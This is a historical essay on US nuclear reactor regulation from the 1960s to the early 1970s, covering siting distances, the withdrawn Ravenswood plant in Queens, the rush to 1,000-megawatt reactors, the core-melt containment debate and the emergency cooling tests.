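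Sporn was right that an engineer cannot design a valve or a wall against an accident that nobody has described. Distance can protect people even from such an accident, and the advisers' limit for cities would have kept some of that advantage. Only the population center distance remained in the final rule, and the staff had stopped basing it on a calculation of what would happen if the building failed and used a fixed multiplier of one and a third instead. Industry complained, correctly, that the multiplier had no technical basis. But the Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's association, wanted to drop the distance until someone worked out a limit on the total dose to the population, which would have left cities less protected in the meantime.

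Most of the other comments in *Comments on Site Criteria* asked for more credit for engineering. Bechtel, a construction company, thought that design could reduce risks more than isolation could. General Electric argued that distance would reduce the chance of harm to the public by a factor of 10 or 100 at most, unless reactors stood perhaps a hundred miles from cities. Japanese companies feared that if their government adopted the American distances, finding a site in Japan for an American reactor would be practically impossible. By contrast, a researcher from the University of Pittsburgh expected the urban population to double within the life of a plant and asked what would keep the low population zone from filling up, a question the final rule did not address.

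The AEC moved reactor design to the top of its list of siting factors and copied whole passages from a redraft by the Atomic Industrial Forum. It also encouraged applicants to show that considerations outside the guide applied to their plants. Consolidated Edison, New York City's electric utility, soon tested how far the AEC would accept such arguments.

### A reactor for Queens

On December 10, 1962, Consolidated Edison applied to build a reactor at Ravenswood, on the East River in Queens, about half a mile from the Queensboro Bridge and a mile and a half from Central Park. At 1,000 electrical megawatts, it would be the largest power reactor in the world, with about five times the capacity of the Dresden reactor in Illinois. The company mainly wanted to save on transmission lines, which cost about $3 million a mile in the city because many had to go underground. It also wanted to avoid the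 smoke from another oil- or coal-burning plant.

The site failed every distance test. For a reactor of this power, the method in TID-14844 gave an exclusion distance of one mile, a low population zone of 16.5 miles and a population center distance of 21.5 miles. The company proposed an exclusion area of 675 by 550 feet. About 28,000 people lived or worked within half a mile during the day, and five million within five miles.

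The building would have to make up for all of that. It was to be a concrete dome 150 feet across and seven feet thick, with two steel shells inside it, set two feet apart. Porous concrete would fill the gap between the shells, and pumps would hold the gap below atmospheric pressure and send any leakage back inside. Consolidated Edison maintained that no radioactive material could escape even if the entire core melted.

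With the standard leak rate, the thyroid dose reaches the limit at 16.5 miles. Half a mile is 33 times closer, so if dose falls with distance to the power of 1.5, the dose there would be about 190 times higher. To keep people at that distance within the limit for the whole accident, the building would have to release roughly 190 times less iodine than the method assumed. Evacuation would make the requirement less strict, but nobody could expect to evacuate central New York quickly.

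Opposition grew quickly in Queens. Some 250 to 300 people came through sleet to a public meeting in February 1963, and the borough's president told them he was against the plant. A city council member introduced a bill to ban industrial reactors from the city. David Lilienthal, the AEC's first chairman, told Congress that he "would not dream" of living in Queens beside a large reactor. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman by then, answered in a speech that he would live next door to a modern nuclear plant. Harland Forbes, the company's chairman, considered some of the public's worries "rather silly" and thought the issue was simple: "Either these plants are safe to build or they're not."

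The AEC's staff, meanwhile, reviewed the design and found through computer studies that the plant would exceed the exposure limits even if every safety system worked as planned. The staff concluded in a draft report that the problem of guaranteeing essentially no release "appears overwhelming". A subcommittee of the safety advisers agreed that radioactive material could bypass the double containment in many ways.

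The staff apparently passed on its doubts, and on January 3, 1964, Consolidated Edison withdrew the application. The company said it could buy cheap hydroelectric power from Canada. One of the advisers noted that this did not fit the company's earlier case for Ravenswood, which had rested on the cost of bringing power into the city. The staff's doubts probably influenced the withdrawal a good deal, but the record does not show how much. The AEC never formally ruled on the plant, so it had not decided whether a better containment building would make it acceptable to put a reactor in the middle of a city.

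### Where the line falls

Forbes's argument has some merit. If a plant will not release anything dangerous, the number of people nearby does not matter, and if it will, rural neighbors deserve protection too. But the argument depends on regulators knowing which accidents can happen. Unlike Ravenswood, Dresden had some margin for error in the list of credible accidents, because it was 14 miles from the nearest population center.

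Mazuzan and Walker note that regulators could never be entirely sure the list was complete. "Credible" also had no numerical definition, and some experts refused to estimate the probability of a major accident, saying that any number would be meaningless. Lawyers and engineers from a University of Michigan research project told the AEC that they could not see how anyone would identify a maximum believable accident as precisely as the rule seemed to require.

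The caution in the rest of the calculation could not make up for an error about containment. If the building around the 1,000-megawatt (thermal) reactor failed at the start, all 6.3 million curies of airborne iodine-131 could escape, whereas an intact building would release about 520 curies in the first two hours. Someone at the edge of the exclusion area would be exposed to about 12,000 times as much. At 13.7 miles, where Part 100 allowed a city to begin, the same formula and the same bad weather give a thyroid dose of about 15,000 rem, fifty times the limit.

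DiNunno and colleagues listed a failed containment among the conceivable conditions their calculation did not cover, and wrote that it would increase the consequences by "many orders of magnitude". Whether they were right to exclude it depended on what a melted core could do to the building, and therefore on the size of the core.

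## The jump to large reactors, 1963 to 1968

Consolidated Edison gave up its plan for a 1,000-megawatt reactor in Queens, but within three years other utilities were ordering reactors of that size for less crowded places. The largest commercial reactor then running in the United States was still Dresden, at about 200 electrical megawatts.

### Oyster Creek and Browns Ferry

Electric utilities were cautious and had done well for decades by making coal-burning plants gradually larger and more efficient. Most of their executives saw a reactor as just a more expensive way to make steam. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) describes how the two leading reactor manufacturers, General Electric and Westinghouse, changed the executives' minds. By the early 1960s both manufacturers had concluded that larger reactors could compete with coal, at least in California and the Northeast, where fuel cost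 more. Westinghouse sold two in the winter of 1962–63. General Electric's last sale had been in 1961, for a plant at Bodega Bay, California, that was threatened by public opposition.

In 1963 General Electric won a contract from Jersey Central Power and Light to build a 515-megawatt plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey. For a fixed price of $66 million, or $128 per kilowatt of capacity, General Electric would build the whole plant and obtain the permits. In theory the utility had only to turn a key, so the industry called this a turnkey contract. General Electric expected to lose money on it, but hoped that a plant that produced power more cheaply than coal would bring in more orders.

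Early in 1964 the utility published its reasoning. It compared Oyster Creek with two coal plants, one on the same site and one beside a mine in western Pennsylvania, and projected lower annual costs for the reactor than for either. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, told President Johnson that this was an "economic breakthrough". Philip Sporn, the utility executive who had objected to planning for unidentified accidents, disagreed when Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked for his view. He thought the price reflected unusually intense competition between two manufacturers, and he pointed out that General Electric had based it on extrapolation instead of experience.

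In 1966 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility in coal country, ordered two General Electric reactors of 1,065 megawatts each for Browns Ferry, Alabama, although it could buy coal exceptionally cheaply. The order convinced many of the doubters. General Electric had again estimated the savings from size by extrapolating from much smaller plants.

| Plant | Ordered | Size (electrical megawatts) | Multiple of Dresden's size | Years since Dresden's completion |
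|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut Yankee | 1962 | 550 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Oyster Creek | 1963 | 515 | 2.6 | 4 |
| Browns Ferry | 1966 | 1,065 (each of two) | 5.3 | 7 |

By Walker's count, utilities ordered 7 reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966, 31 in 1967 and 17 in 1968. Reactors' share of the generating capacity ordered rose from 17 percent in 1965 to 49 percent in 1967. Sporn later called this surge the "great bandwagon market". Morone and Woodhouse count 21 orders for 1966 and describe those reactors as six times more powerful than any then running, but that multiple is too high even for Browns Ferry. Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power* puts the total capacity of the roughly 50 reactors ordered in 1966 and 1967 at a little over 41,000 megawatts. That averages about 820 megawatts each, four times Dresden's capacity.

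Oyster Creek began commercial operation in 1969. In the six years after it was ordered, the AEC had issued construction permits for 38 larger plants, 28 of them between 800 and 1,100 megawatts. The builders of those 28 had moved up one size, and in some cases two, before the first of the large turnkey plants had run.

### Why utilities bought them

Under the turnkey contracts, the manufacturer paid if an untried design cost more than expected, which removed the most obvious reason for a utility to wait. General Electric and Westinghouse sold twelve plants on these terms in the three years after Oyster Creek and lost hundreds of millions of dollars. Even a $200 million loss would average about $17 million a plant, a quarter of what Jersey Central paid for Oyster Creek. According to The New Atlantis' *Democracy and the Nuclear Stalemate* (2020), the manufacturers also charged less per unit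 of output for larger plants under these contracts.

Under these contracts, a utility knew the price of a plant, but nobody would know what it cost to build until it was finished. General Electric stopped offering turnkey contracts in June 1966, and Westinghouse followed. Most of the orders in 1966 and 1967 therefore came from utilities that would bear much more of any cost overrun themselves but had seen only promotional prices for large reactors.

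Competition from coal also pushed manufacturers to build larger reactors. When a utility considered a reactor, coal companies often cut their prices, sometimes for the utility's existing plants as well. Some utilities asked for reactor bids only to bargain with their coal suppliers. A reactor cost more to build than a coal plant but less to fuel, so a manufacturer could best improve its bid by lowering the construction cost per kilowatt. Larger reactors helped because one control room and one set of foundations can serve a 1,000-megawatt plant as well as a 200-megawatt one.

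In 1965 coal companies stopped cutting prices, because demand for electricity was growing fast enough for them to sell their coal anyway. Coal transport costs had also begun to rise. Congress had passed the Clean Air Act in 1963, and utilities could see they might soon have to pay for cleaner smokestacks. Uranium, meanwhile, was getting cheaper. The government held its price at $8.00 a pound until 1970, but buyers were negotiating prices as low as $4.50 for delivery after that.

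Few utilities could have used such large plants alone, because a utility must be able to lose its biggest plant without warning and still supply its customers. A 1,000-megawatt reactor would have been a third of the capacity of a 3,000-megawatt utility. In the 1960s more and more utilities linked their grids in power pools, built plants jointly and sold one another their surplus power. In a 15,000-megawatt pool, the same reactor would have been about 7 percent of capacity. Utilities also had little fear of building too much, because demand had long been growing by about 7 percent a year, which doubles it every ten years. The Northeast blackout of November 1965 gave them another argument for reserve capacity.

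Since the early 1950s, coal plant manufacturers had practiced what Walker calls design by extrapolation. They designed larger units from calculations, without waiting for operating experience with smaller ones. Stronger materials and computers made this easier, and designers added large margins for error. The method seemed to work, so the same companies used it when they built reactors. It became clear only in the late 1960s that the biggest coal units were disappointing. One utility executive had hoped that his new machines would run like the old ones, but reported that "They sure as hell don't." By then utilities had already ordered dozens of large reactors designed the same way.

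Government support made nuclear power cheaper and less risky for its buyers. The AEC owned the plants that enriched uranium for fuel and did most of the research on waste. It also licensed power reactors under a section of the 1954 act meant for research facilities, which spared utilities an antitrust review until Congress changed the law in 1970. The commercial section required the AEC to find that reactors had "practical value", and the AEC maintained that it could not do so without long operating experience. This was a legal position about commerce and did not oblige the AEC to doubt the reactors' safety, but the agency was approving reactors of 1,000 megawatts while formally holding that experience was too short to show that they were useful.

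The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 provided $560 million to pay claims after a nuclear accident, nearly all of it from the government, and capped the industry's liability at that amount. Plant owners paid fees for this cover, but Walker considers it a bargain. The cap did not rise with a reactor's power, so a utility that ordered a reactor five times as large was not liable for any more damage. In *Is Nuclear Returning Too Fast or Too Slow?* (Hochman and Dotson, 2023), Taylor Dotson suggests that the act and the enthusiasm of the period led to poor design choices. The act weakened one reason for caution, but it cannot explain the timing of the jump to large reactors, since it had been in force for five years before anyone ordered a reactor of even 500 megawatts.

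### The people who had to check the designs

The AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 60 percent, from 339 people in 1964 to 540 in 1971. These figures include plant inspectors and the staff who licensed medical and industrial uses of radioactive materials. Even in 1971, the regulatory staff made up less than a tenth of the AEC's workforce of around 7,000. Seaborg estimated in 1967 that the commissioners spent about a sixth of their time on regulation. Walker writes that the AEC's other offices recognized the importance of reactor safety but also saw some advantage in keeping the regulatory staff isolated, small and overworked, because a zealous one might interfere with their programs.

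Peter Morris, who ran the division that reviewed applications, complained in November 1966 that his staff was already "swamped". Utilities then ordered 31 reactors in 1967, the busiest year of the period. The fifteen members of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards usually met as a full committee for three days a month, or about 36 days a year. Subcommittees did much of the detailed work, but the full committee still had little more than a day for each new reactor, and it also had to review plants that were ready for operating licenses.

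The two-step licensing system also worked less well as the number of plants under construction grew. Leaving some safety questions for later was a reasonable risk with a few plants, but with dozens, a problem discovered at one could mean changing many others that were already half built.

### The case for growing more slowly

Morone and Woodhouse judged this period more harshly in *The Demise of Nuclear Energy?* (1989) than in their earlier book, *Averting Catastrophe*. They argued that nobody had thoroughly debated the nuclear program's strategies, so decisions did not always rest on the best information available. They also argued that the technology could have developed differently. The publisher's summary, as reproduced by the bookseller Powell's, identifies the scale-up and spread of reactors as the choices that most needed to be different.

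Their argument, as in the earlier book, rests on the conditions for trial and error. Large reactors made each mistake expensive, and long construction times delayed feedback. Utilities ordered 75 reactors from 1965 through 1968, all before Oyster Creek had begun commercial operation. Nearly every order was for a light-water reactor, a type the Navy had chosen for submarines partly because it was compact and could be ready quickly. The only exception among the seven reactors ordered in 1965 was a gas-cooled design for Colorado. Engineers had little experience with other designs at commercial size to compare with the light-water reactor, and each further order made it more expensive to change course.

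David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, had made a more general version of this argument, which he called the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes him as saying that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve this. He advised choosing technologies whose mistakes are easy to find and correct, keeping several options open, and preferring many small units to a few very large ones that depend on specialized infrastructure.

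Nuclear power did badly by those standards. Its plants were large and expensive, took years to build, and needed a separate industry to enrich their fuel. Collingridge concluded that technologies this inflexible should not be developed at all. Morone and Woodhouse did not go that far, because they thought different choices could have produced a more acceptable kind of nuclear power.

Some of the inflexibility came with the physics, since a light-water reactor needs enriched fuel whatever its size, but the size of the reactors ordered in the 1960s was a choice. The Yankee plant at Rowe, Massachusetts, had a 140-megawatt Westinghouse reactor, and its owners built it for 20 percent less than the original estimate. A bad design at that size would have cost far less to correct than one at 1,000 megawatts. That supports Morone and Woodhouse over Collingridge, though one successful plant is weak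 evidence, and several other early plants ran well over budget.

According to Bernard Spinrad in *Book Reviews*, the main alternatives that *The Demise of Nuclear Energy?* considers are picking another type of reactor, insisting on inherent safety from the start, returning nuclear power to a federal monopoly, and perfecting smaller plants before building larger ones. Spinrad, who had worked on reactors since 1946, liked the book but thought it paid too little attention to the AEC's 1962 report to the president on civilian nuclear power. In his account, the report created a sense of panic in Congress and the industry by suggesting that nuclear power would have to grow too fast for anyone to build small reactors at a deliberate pace or look at alternatives.

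Suppose utilities had scaled up more slowly, ordering 400-megawatt plants in 1962, running them for two years, and then doubling the size. If each plant took six years from order to operation, as Oyster Creek did, the 400-megawatt plants would have started in 1968. Utilities would have ordered 800-megawatt plants in 1970 and started them in 1976. The first 1,000-megawatt plants actually entered service in 1973 and 1974, so the slower course would have delayed the largest reactors by some years, but not decades.

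The harder problem was the total amount of power. To get 41,000 megawatts from plants the size of Oyster Creek, utilities would have had to buy 80 reactors in 1966 and 1967 instead of about 50. An overworked staff would have had 30 more reactors to review, though each review would have been easier if the reactors shared one design. More probably, utilities would have bought fewer reactors and more coal plants, whose smoke also did harm. Spinrad is right that the growth forecasts made patience look impossible, but they don't show that it was, because utilities could choose how much of that growth to meet with nuclear power.

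### What the manufacturers could say in reply

The manufacturers had some good arguments. They had successfully enlarged coal plants in the same way for more than a decade, their designs included wide margins, and larger reactors promised cheaper power. Small reactors had also run reliably and worked at somewhat higher power than their original ratings, which suggested the designers' calculations were cautious.

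The comparison with coal was weaker than it looked. The size of new coal and oil plants built for round-the-clock supply a little more than doubled during the 1950s, while the largest reactors on order went from about 200 megawatts to more than 1,000 in roughly half that time. Walker reports that the Joint Committee, which strongly supported nuclear power, worried that manufacturers had never attempted so large a jump at once with conventional plants. A coal plant that falls short of expectations also loses its owner money but does not endanger a city.

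Safety margins help when designers understand a process and are unsure only of its size, as with decay heat. But designers can't choose a margin to cover an effect that nobody has thought of and that appears only in larger machines. Finding such effects is one of the main reasons to run a plant of intermediate size first.

Thomas Hochman gives a more general reply in his exchange with Dotson about today's reactor designs. He argues that people can only find out whether reactors will become cheaper with practice, and whether companies can build them on schedule, by building them. This is true, but it is a weak argument for building them large. Dotson gives the example of wind turbines, which manufacturers started small and enlarged gradually as they gained experience. Hochman's argument is strongest where a small version would teach little about a large one, or would be so uneconomic that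 nobody would buy it. Utilities did regard small reactors as uneconomic in the early 1960s, so a gradual approach would probably have required more public money.

### Too soon for trust, for cost or for safety

The evidence that growing reactors too fast did harm is weakest for the loss of public trust. *The Demise of Nuclear Energy?* concludes that confidence would have survived if officials had made different decisions about safety early on. Dotson also thinks mistakes made during a hasty scale-up fed mistrust. But residents of Queens and the California coast were already fighting reactors in 1963, before the rush of orders began. Other things changed too, including attitudes to government and big business. Spinrad recalls that many liberals turned against nuclear power once private companies had taken it over. France also built large light-water reactors, under a state-owned utility, and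 Spinrad considered its program the world's most successful. Dotson attributes the French result partly to luck, but it still suggests that large reactors did not by themselves make public support impossible.

The evidence on cost is much stronger. The manufacturers lost heavily on the turnkey plants, which proved their estimates wrong within a few years. The utilities' estimates for later plants were no better. Komanoff's *Dismal Science Meets Dismal Subject* finds that advocates failed to foresee most of a sixfold rise in real costs. It attributes the rise to more complex plants, a larger scope of work and closer regulation, not to size alone. But a few finished plants are enough to learn what construction costs, so a utility that waited for the first large reactors to be completed would have had a much better basis for its decision.

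On safety, the AEC could have learned a good deal about valves, welds, vibration and operators from two or three years of running Oyster Creek, but it would have learned almost nothing about the worst accident. To understand that accident, the AEC needed calculations and experiments on what happens when a large core loses its cooling, and it could have asked for those before granting the permits.

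A core with five times the power holds about five times the fission products and gives off five times the decay heat. If it has the same shape and produces the same power per unit of volume, its surface area is only about three times as large, so each square meter has to pass about 1.7 times as much heat. In 1966 and 1967 the AEC came to doubt that a containment building could withstand such a core melting. By the end of 1966, utilities had ordered 27 reactors in two years.

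## Emergency cooling after containment could no longer be guaranteed, 1966 to 1974

The AEC's siting calculation assumed that a core could melt inside a containment building that stayed intact. Minutes of a November 1965 meeting still treat a melted core and a failed building as independent events. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance and they were independent, the chance of both would be one in a million. But if the melted core itself broke the building, the chance of both would be one in a thousand. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several safety systems they had assumed were independent.

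### How a melted core could break the building

Decay heat was the main problem. By the fifth-root approximation, a reactor of 3,000 thermal megawatts gives off about 180 gigajoules in the first hour after shutdown. Melting 100 tonnes of cold uranium dioxide, roughly the amount of fuel in such a core, takes only about 140 gigajoules. Boiling water would carry off much of the heat at first, but once the water was gone, the remaining heat would be more than enough to melt the fuel.

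Experts were confident that a small reactor's containment building would hold even if the fuel melted through the steel vessel. A large core sheds heat less easily, so it was more likely to keep melting down through the vessel and then the concrete floor. Engineers called this the China Syndrome, after the idea that the fuel would melt through the earth to China. *The Commercial Demand is Born*, part of an online history of reactor safety, puts the depth the fuel would likely reach at less than 100 feet.

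The containment building could also fail above the floor, from burning hydrogen, steam pressure, or an explosion if molten fuel fell into water. Steam pressure was a growing concern because, as Walker points out, manufacturers had not enlarged these buildings in proportion to their reactors.

### Dresden 3 and Indian Point 2

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards already knew of one accident that a containment building might not survive. In 1965 it reviewed a second reactor at Dresden, a 715-megawatt (electric) unit. David Okrent, a physicist on the committee, asked what would happen if the reactor vessel burst. A General Electric representative answered that the building could withstand a partial break but not a complete one. The committee approved the plant because the site was rural, but it wrote to the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, asking for better vessel inspections and for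 designs that could cope with a burst vessel. Industry reacted angrily. A spokesman for one vessel maker said the possibility of a massive failure "has been reduced to zero". The AEC's staff tightened the requirements for making and inspecting vessels but did not require designs that could survive a burst.

In 1966 Commonwealth Edison applied to build Dresden 3, a copy of Dresden 2, and one committee member expected "a very easy time". The committee was also reviewing Consolidated Edison's second reactor at Indian Point, which at 916 megawatts was about three times as large as the first. In June the committee asked what would happen if the Dresden core melted. Neither Commonwealth Edison nor General Electric had a satisfactory answer, and the committee put off deciding on both plants.

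General Electric had no way to deal with a melted core, so it offered more emergency cooling. Westinghouse, which was supplying Indian Point 2, also added emergency cooling. It proposed a core catcher as well, a water-cooled steel structure under the reactor vessel to catch and solidify the molten fuel, but did not regard it as proven.

The committee decided to approve both plants and to send Seaborg a strongly worded letter. By mid-August its members had drafted the letter, which asked for more reliable emergency cooling and for reactors that could withstand a core melt even if that cooling failed, both within about two years. The commissioners met the committee on September 8 and asked it to hold the letter back. They worried that the public would misunderstand it, since Indian Point 2 already had opponents, and Seaborg feared it would harm the industry. He proposed a task force instead.

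Some members of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards protested that they had approved the two plants only on the understanding that the letter would go out. But the committee gave way, partly because it hoped the task force would do some good and partly because it did not want to look hostile to the industry. On October 3 a licensing board cleared the way for construction at Indian Point. Nine days later the committee sent a list of research topics, its *Report on Reactor Safety Research Program* (1966). The first topic was a "vigorous" program on how large masses of molten fuel interact with water and steam. The committee also wanted industry to develop safeguards for a broken pipe followed by a failure of emergency cooling. It kept most of the substance of the August draft but dropped the two-year goal.

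That same month, two of the 103 fuel assemblies in the Fermi breeder reactor near Detroit partly melted. On October 5 operators noticed control rods out of position and two abnormally hot spots, and then heard radiation alarms. Finding the cause took months. Pieces of zirconium had come loose and blocked the flow of liquid sodium to the fuel. Designers had installed them to spread out molten fuel in an accident, but the construction drawings did not show them. Because Fermi was small and of a different type, the accident revealed little about large light-water reactors, but it showed that a safety device can start an accident nobody has thought of.

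### What the Ergen task force concluded

The AEC chose William Ergen, a reactor safety expert at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, to lead the task force. Six of its other members came from industry and five from national laboratories and nonprofit institutes that the AEC funded. In December 1966, Ergen told the advisory committee that, with those members, the final report might be "too optimistic". The AEC had asked for the report in about two months, but the task force took a year.

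According to Walker, the members agreed that if a pipe broke and emergency cooling failed, the containment building would probably fail too. The report published in October 1967 was more guarded, saying that knowledge was "insufficient to conclude with certainty" that existing buildings would hold. It also described how the fuel could get through the containment within a few hours to a few days if the largest pipe broke completely and emergency cooling was ineffective.

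The task force's members disagreed about how much anyone knew about emergency cooling. Based on small laboratory experiments, the report said that utilities could rely on existing systems to prevent a melt. Ergen and a minority thought that many of the conclusions were judgments, not solid facts. They considered writing a dissent but dropped the idea when the others agreed to revisions. The task force also wanted stricter standards for pipes, pumps and valves, some of which had already leaked because of poor design or faulty welds. For reactors that could survive a melt, it recommended only a "small-scale, tempered effort".

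The AEC published the report with a press release that gave no hint of its contents. It also withdrew the report number, which made copies harder to find. According to NRC's *Severe Accident Regulatory Decisions* (2025), the advisory committee replied in February 1968 by again asking for a vigorous program on large core melts and for work on protective measures that could cope with one. The AEC's regulatory staff also thought the task force had been too confident about emergency cooling, because existing tests did not adequately cover the question.

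### Why the AEC did not rely on core catchers

The AEC considered strengthening the containment building, the last barrier. Morone and Woodhouse list larger buildings, double or triple shells, and systems to vent hydrogen or burn it off before much built up. Each measure addressed only some of the ways containment could fail. A stronger shell, for example, would not stop fuel from melting through the floor, and a core catcher, meant to hold that fuel, would not relieve rising pressure. Because nobody knew how a large melted core would behave, nobody could show that any combination of these measures would be enough.

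This was a good reason not to promise that the containment building would hold, but a weaker reason to leave out core catchers. If fuel melting through the floor was one of the likelier ways to lose containment, even an unreliable core catcher would have reduced the risk. Emergency cooling was also unproven. The advisory committee had wanted work on both, and cost and timing probably influenced the choice of cooling over core catchers. The committee was willing to require more of reactors near cities, but the AEC's staff held that any new feature would have to go into every plant. The AEC also did not want to disrupt a boom in reactor orders.

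Later designers found core catchers practical. The European Pressurized Reactor has one with 170 square meters of floor on which molten fuel can spread and cool. This suggests that the research the committee asked for could have produced a usable design, though it does not prove that engineers could have built a reliable core catcher in 1967.

### Emergency cooling for the largest break

The AEC put most of its effort into keeping the core from melting. Before 1966, emergency cooling systems were sized for fairly small leaks, and some of the oldest plants had "virtually no" emergency cooling. From 1966, new plants had to cope with a complete break of the largest cooling pipe, with water pouring out of both ends.

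In a pressurized-water reactor, the type Westinghouse sold, high pressure keeps the cooling water from boiling. If a large pipe breaks, the pressure collapses, and much of the water turns to steam and rushes out in what engineers call the blowdown. Several large tanks near the reactor hold water under gas pressure. Once the reactor's pressure drops below that of the tanks, they open and the gas pushes their water into the reactor, without a pump or an operator.

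The tanks hold a limited amount of water, so pumps then take over. Low-pressure pumps deliver water after a large break. After a small break, the reactor may stay for some time at a pressure too high for these pumps to force water in, so there are high-pressure pumps as well. Every pump has a backup. Designers also shielded the equipment from pieces of pipe that the escaping steam might throw.

General Electric's boiling-water reactors already had sprays above the core and a separate injection system. In 1966 the company added a system to flood the core from below, and valves that would lower the pressure automatically so that the low-pressure systems could work.

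Duplicate equipment protects against a pump that fails to start, but it doesn't help if the water flows out through the broken pipe before it reaches the fuel. The advisory committee had noticed this possibility when it accepted Westinghouse's tanks. *The Commercial Demand is Born* quotes a passage in which the committee said that after a break in a pipe carrying cool water to the reactor, much of the water from the remaining tanks might leave the vessel through the inlet.

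### A question with no natural end

As long as regulators trusted the containment building, the main question for each plant was whether the building and the site could cope with the maximum credible accident. People could disagree about the figures, but there were only a limited number of issues to settle.

To rely on prevention, regulators had to foresee every credible cause of a core melt and show that the emergency systems would deal with it. According to Morone and Woodhouse, for a single pipe break regulators had to estimate the temperatures throughout the core, the effects of losing the water, how violent the steam would be when new water arrived, how the cladding would react with that steam, and how fast to inject the water. Some of these were almost impossible to calculate without melting a core. Somebody could also always raise another possible cause, such as a burst vessel, a turbine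 throwing off pieces of metal, or a hidden connection between two systems that looked separate.

By 1967 the staff and the advisory committee were asking whether cold emergency water could crack a hot steel vessel. A crack through the whole wall would let the water drain out.

Morone and Woodhouse somewhat overstate the contrast. The old question had been limited partly because regulators assumed the containment building would hold. Once they dropped that assumption, containment also raised open-ended questions about molten fuel, steam and hydrogen. But a containment building, like distance, can limit the harm from an accident nobody foresaw.

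General Electric suggested that better emergency cooling might justify "compensating adjustments" in the equipment for limiting an accident's effects. The AEC did not accept this trade. Clifford Beck of the regulatory staff told the commissioners that plants needed both the better cooling and that equipment until the chance of a major accident was negligible.

The open-ended process made reactors more expensive to build. Morone and Woodhouse cite government estimates that reactors due to start in the early 1970s needed about 3.5 hours of construction labor per kilowatt, compared with 8.5 hours for those due in the early 1980s and 13 to 18 hours for those due in the mid-1980s. Safety changes caused only part of this increase, and the industry maintained that many of them did not make plants safer.

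### Fewer tests, and later ones

The AEC had planned since the early 1960s to melt a small reactor core on purpose. The Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT) reactor in Idaho would have a thermal power of 50 megawatts and its own containment. Researchers would break a pipe, cut off the cooling and study what came out of the fuel. In 1967 the AEC changed the program's purpose to testing whether emergency cooling worked.

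The change was reasonable, since public safety now depended on emergency cooling. But it removed the one large experiment on a melted core, and little replaced it. The advisory committee and the regulatory staff both asked for studies of reactors that could survive a melt. Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor development division, ignored the requests.

Redesigning LOFT stopped most construction for two years. Shaw's insistence on strict quality standards and poor management by the contractor, Phillips Petroleum, caused more delay.

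| Date of forecast | When researchers expected to test a loss of coolant with a nuclear core |
|---|---|
| January 1964 | Winter of 1968 |
| July 1965 | April 1969 |
| 1967 | May to December 1971 |
| Early 1970 | Late 1974 |
| Actual date | December 1978 |

AEC spending on light-water safety research also fell, from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million a year from 1968 to 1971. The Vietnam War had squeezed the federal budget, and the commissioners and Congress's Joint Committee wanted fast progress on breeder reactors. The president's budget office asked why safety research should cost more when the AEC was already licensing plants it had judged safe. The AEC replied that most of these licenses were construction permits, and that it had to resolve many safety issues before it could allow the plants to run.

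The manufacturers did not think they needed the research. Theodore Rockwell, who led an industry review of the program, complained that the research concentrated on very unlikely accidents. He said that researchers could not simulate an instant, complete pipe break "because things don't break that way". He may have been right about pipes, and according to the NRC, the advisory committee acknowledged in 2000 that replacing the complete break with a less extreme one might have benefits. But his argument did not resolve the doubt about whether the water would reach the core.

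### Emergency water that missed the core

In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four small tests to prepare for LOFT, using equipment called Semiscale. The imitation core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and electric heaters simulated decay heat. The researchers let the hot water escape and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure in the vessel blocked the emergency water, about 90 percent of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core, and the contractor reported "little or no cooling".

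Semiscale was a poor copy of a real plant. It had one cooling loop instead of the two to four in a power reactor, so the emergency water had fewer ways to reach the core. The tests therefore did not show that a real system would fail. But the result surprised the researchers, which cast doubt on the calculations manufacturers used to show that their systems would work. One of the scientists said they felt fairly sure they could flood a real core but could not put a number on the safety margin.

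Tests at Oak Ridge raised a second doubt. Hot cladding can swell until it blocks the flow of water between the fuel tubes, and it can turn brittle and shatter. Industry experiments had put the swelling at no more than 60 percent, but Oak Ridge found that it might exceed 100 percent. Manufacturers believed that cladding would survive below 2,700°F, but the Oak Ridge samples became seriously brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F or thirty-five minutes at 1,950°F. In April 1967, the advisory committee had written to Shaw that researchers were paying too little attention to distorted fuel.

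Stephen Hanauer, a former chairman of the advisory committee, led a staff task force to work out what the results meant. He learned that eight of the twelve researchers supporting LOFT in Idaho were about to lose their jobs, and that there was no money to reassemble the dismantled Semiscale equipment. He asked, "Where else are we in trouble and don't know it?"

The AEC tried to keep the results quiet, and at first did not even tell the Joint Committee. The *Washington Post* reported them on May 26, 1971.

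### From interim limits to the hearings

In June 1971, before Hanauer's group had finished, the AEC issued interim criteria. Every plant had to show by calculation that after the worst pipe break its cladding would stay below 2,300°F and cool down before it turned brittle, and that no more than 1 percent of the cladding would react with water or steam. Manufacturers also had to assume that all the emergency water injected during the blowdown would miss the core. This assumed loss was a quarter to a third of the total, far less than in Semiscale, because the AEC expected the rest to reach the core once the pressure had fallen.

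A plant that could not meet the limits at full power could comply simply by running at lower power. Two reactors at Turkey Point in Florida faced a cut of 7 or 8 percent, and Indian Point 2 faced a cut of about 2 percent. The industry strongly disliked the idea of these cuts, but they were small compared with the shutdown of all operating reactors that some critics had demanded over the same problem.

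The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded in 1969 to oppose the misuse of technology, concluded in July that emergency cooling was "likely to fail". It had no new data and relied mainly on the Semiscale tests and on gaps in the AEC's knowledge. Some government experts had similar doubts but put them more mildly. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge, passed on his staff's concern that the 2,300°F limit would not always keep cladding from turning brittle. In December the board considering an operating license for Indian Point 2 said it did not have enough information to grant one.

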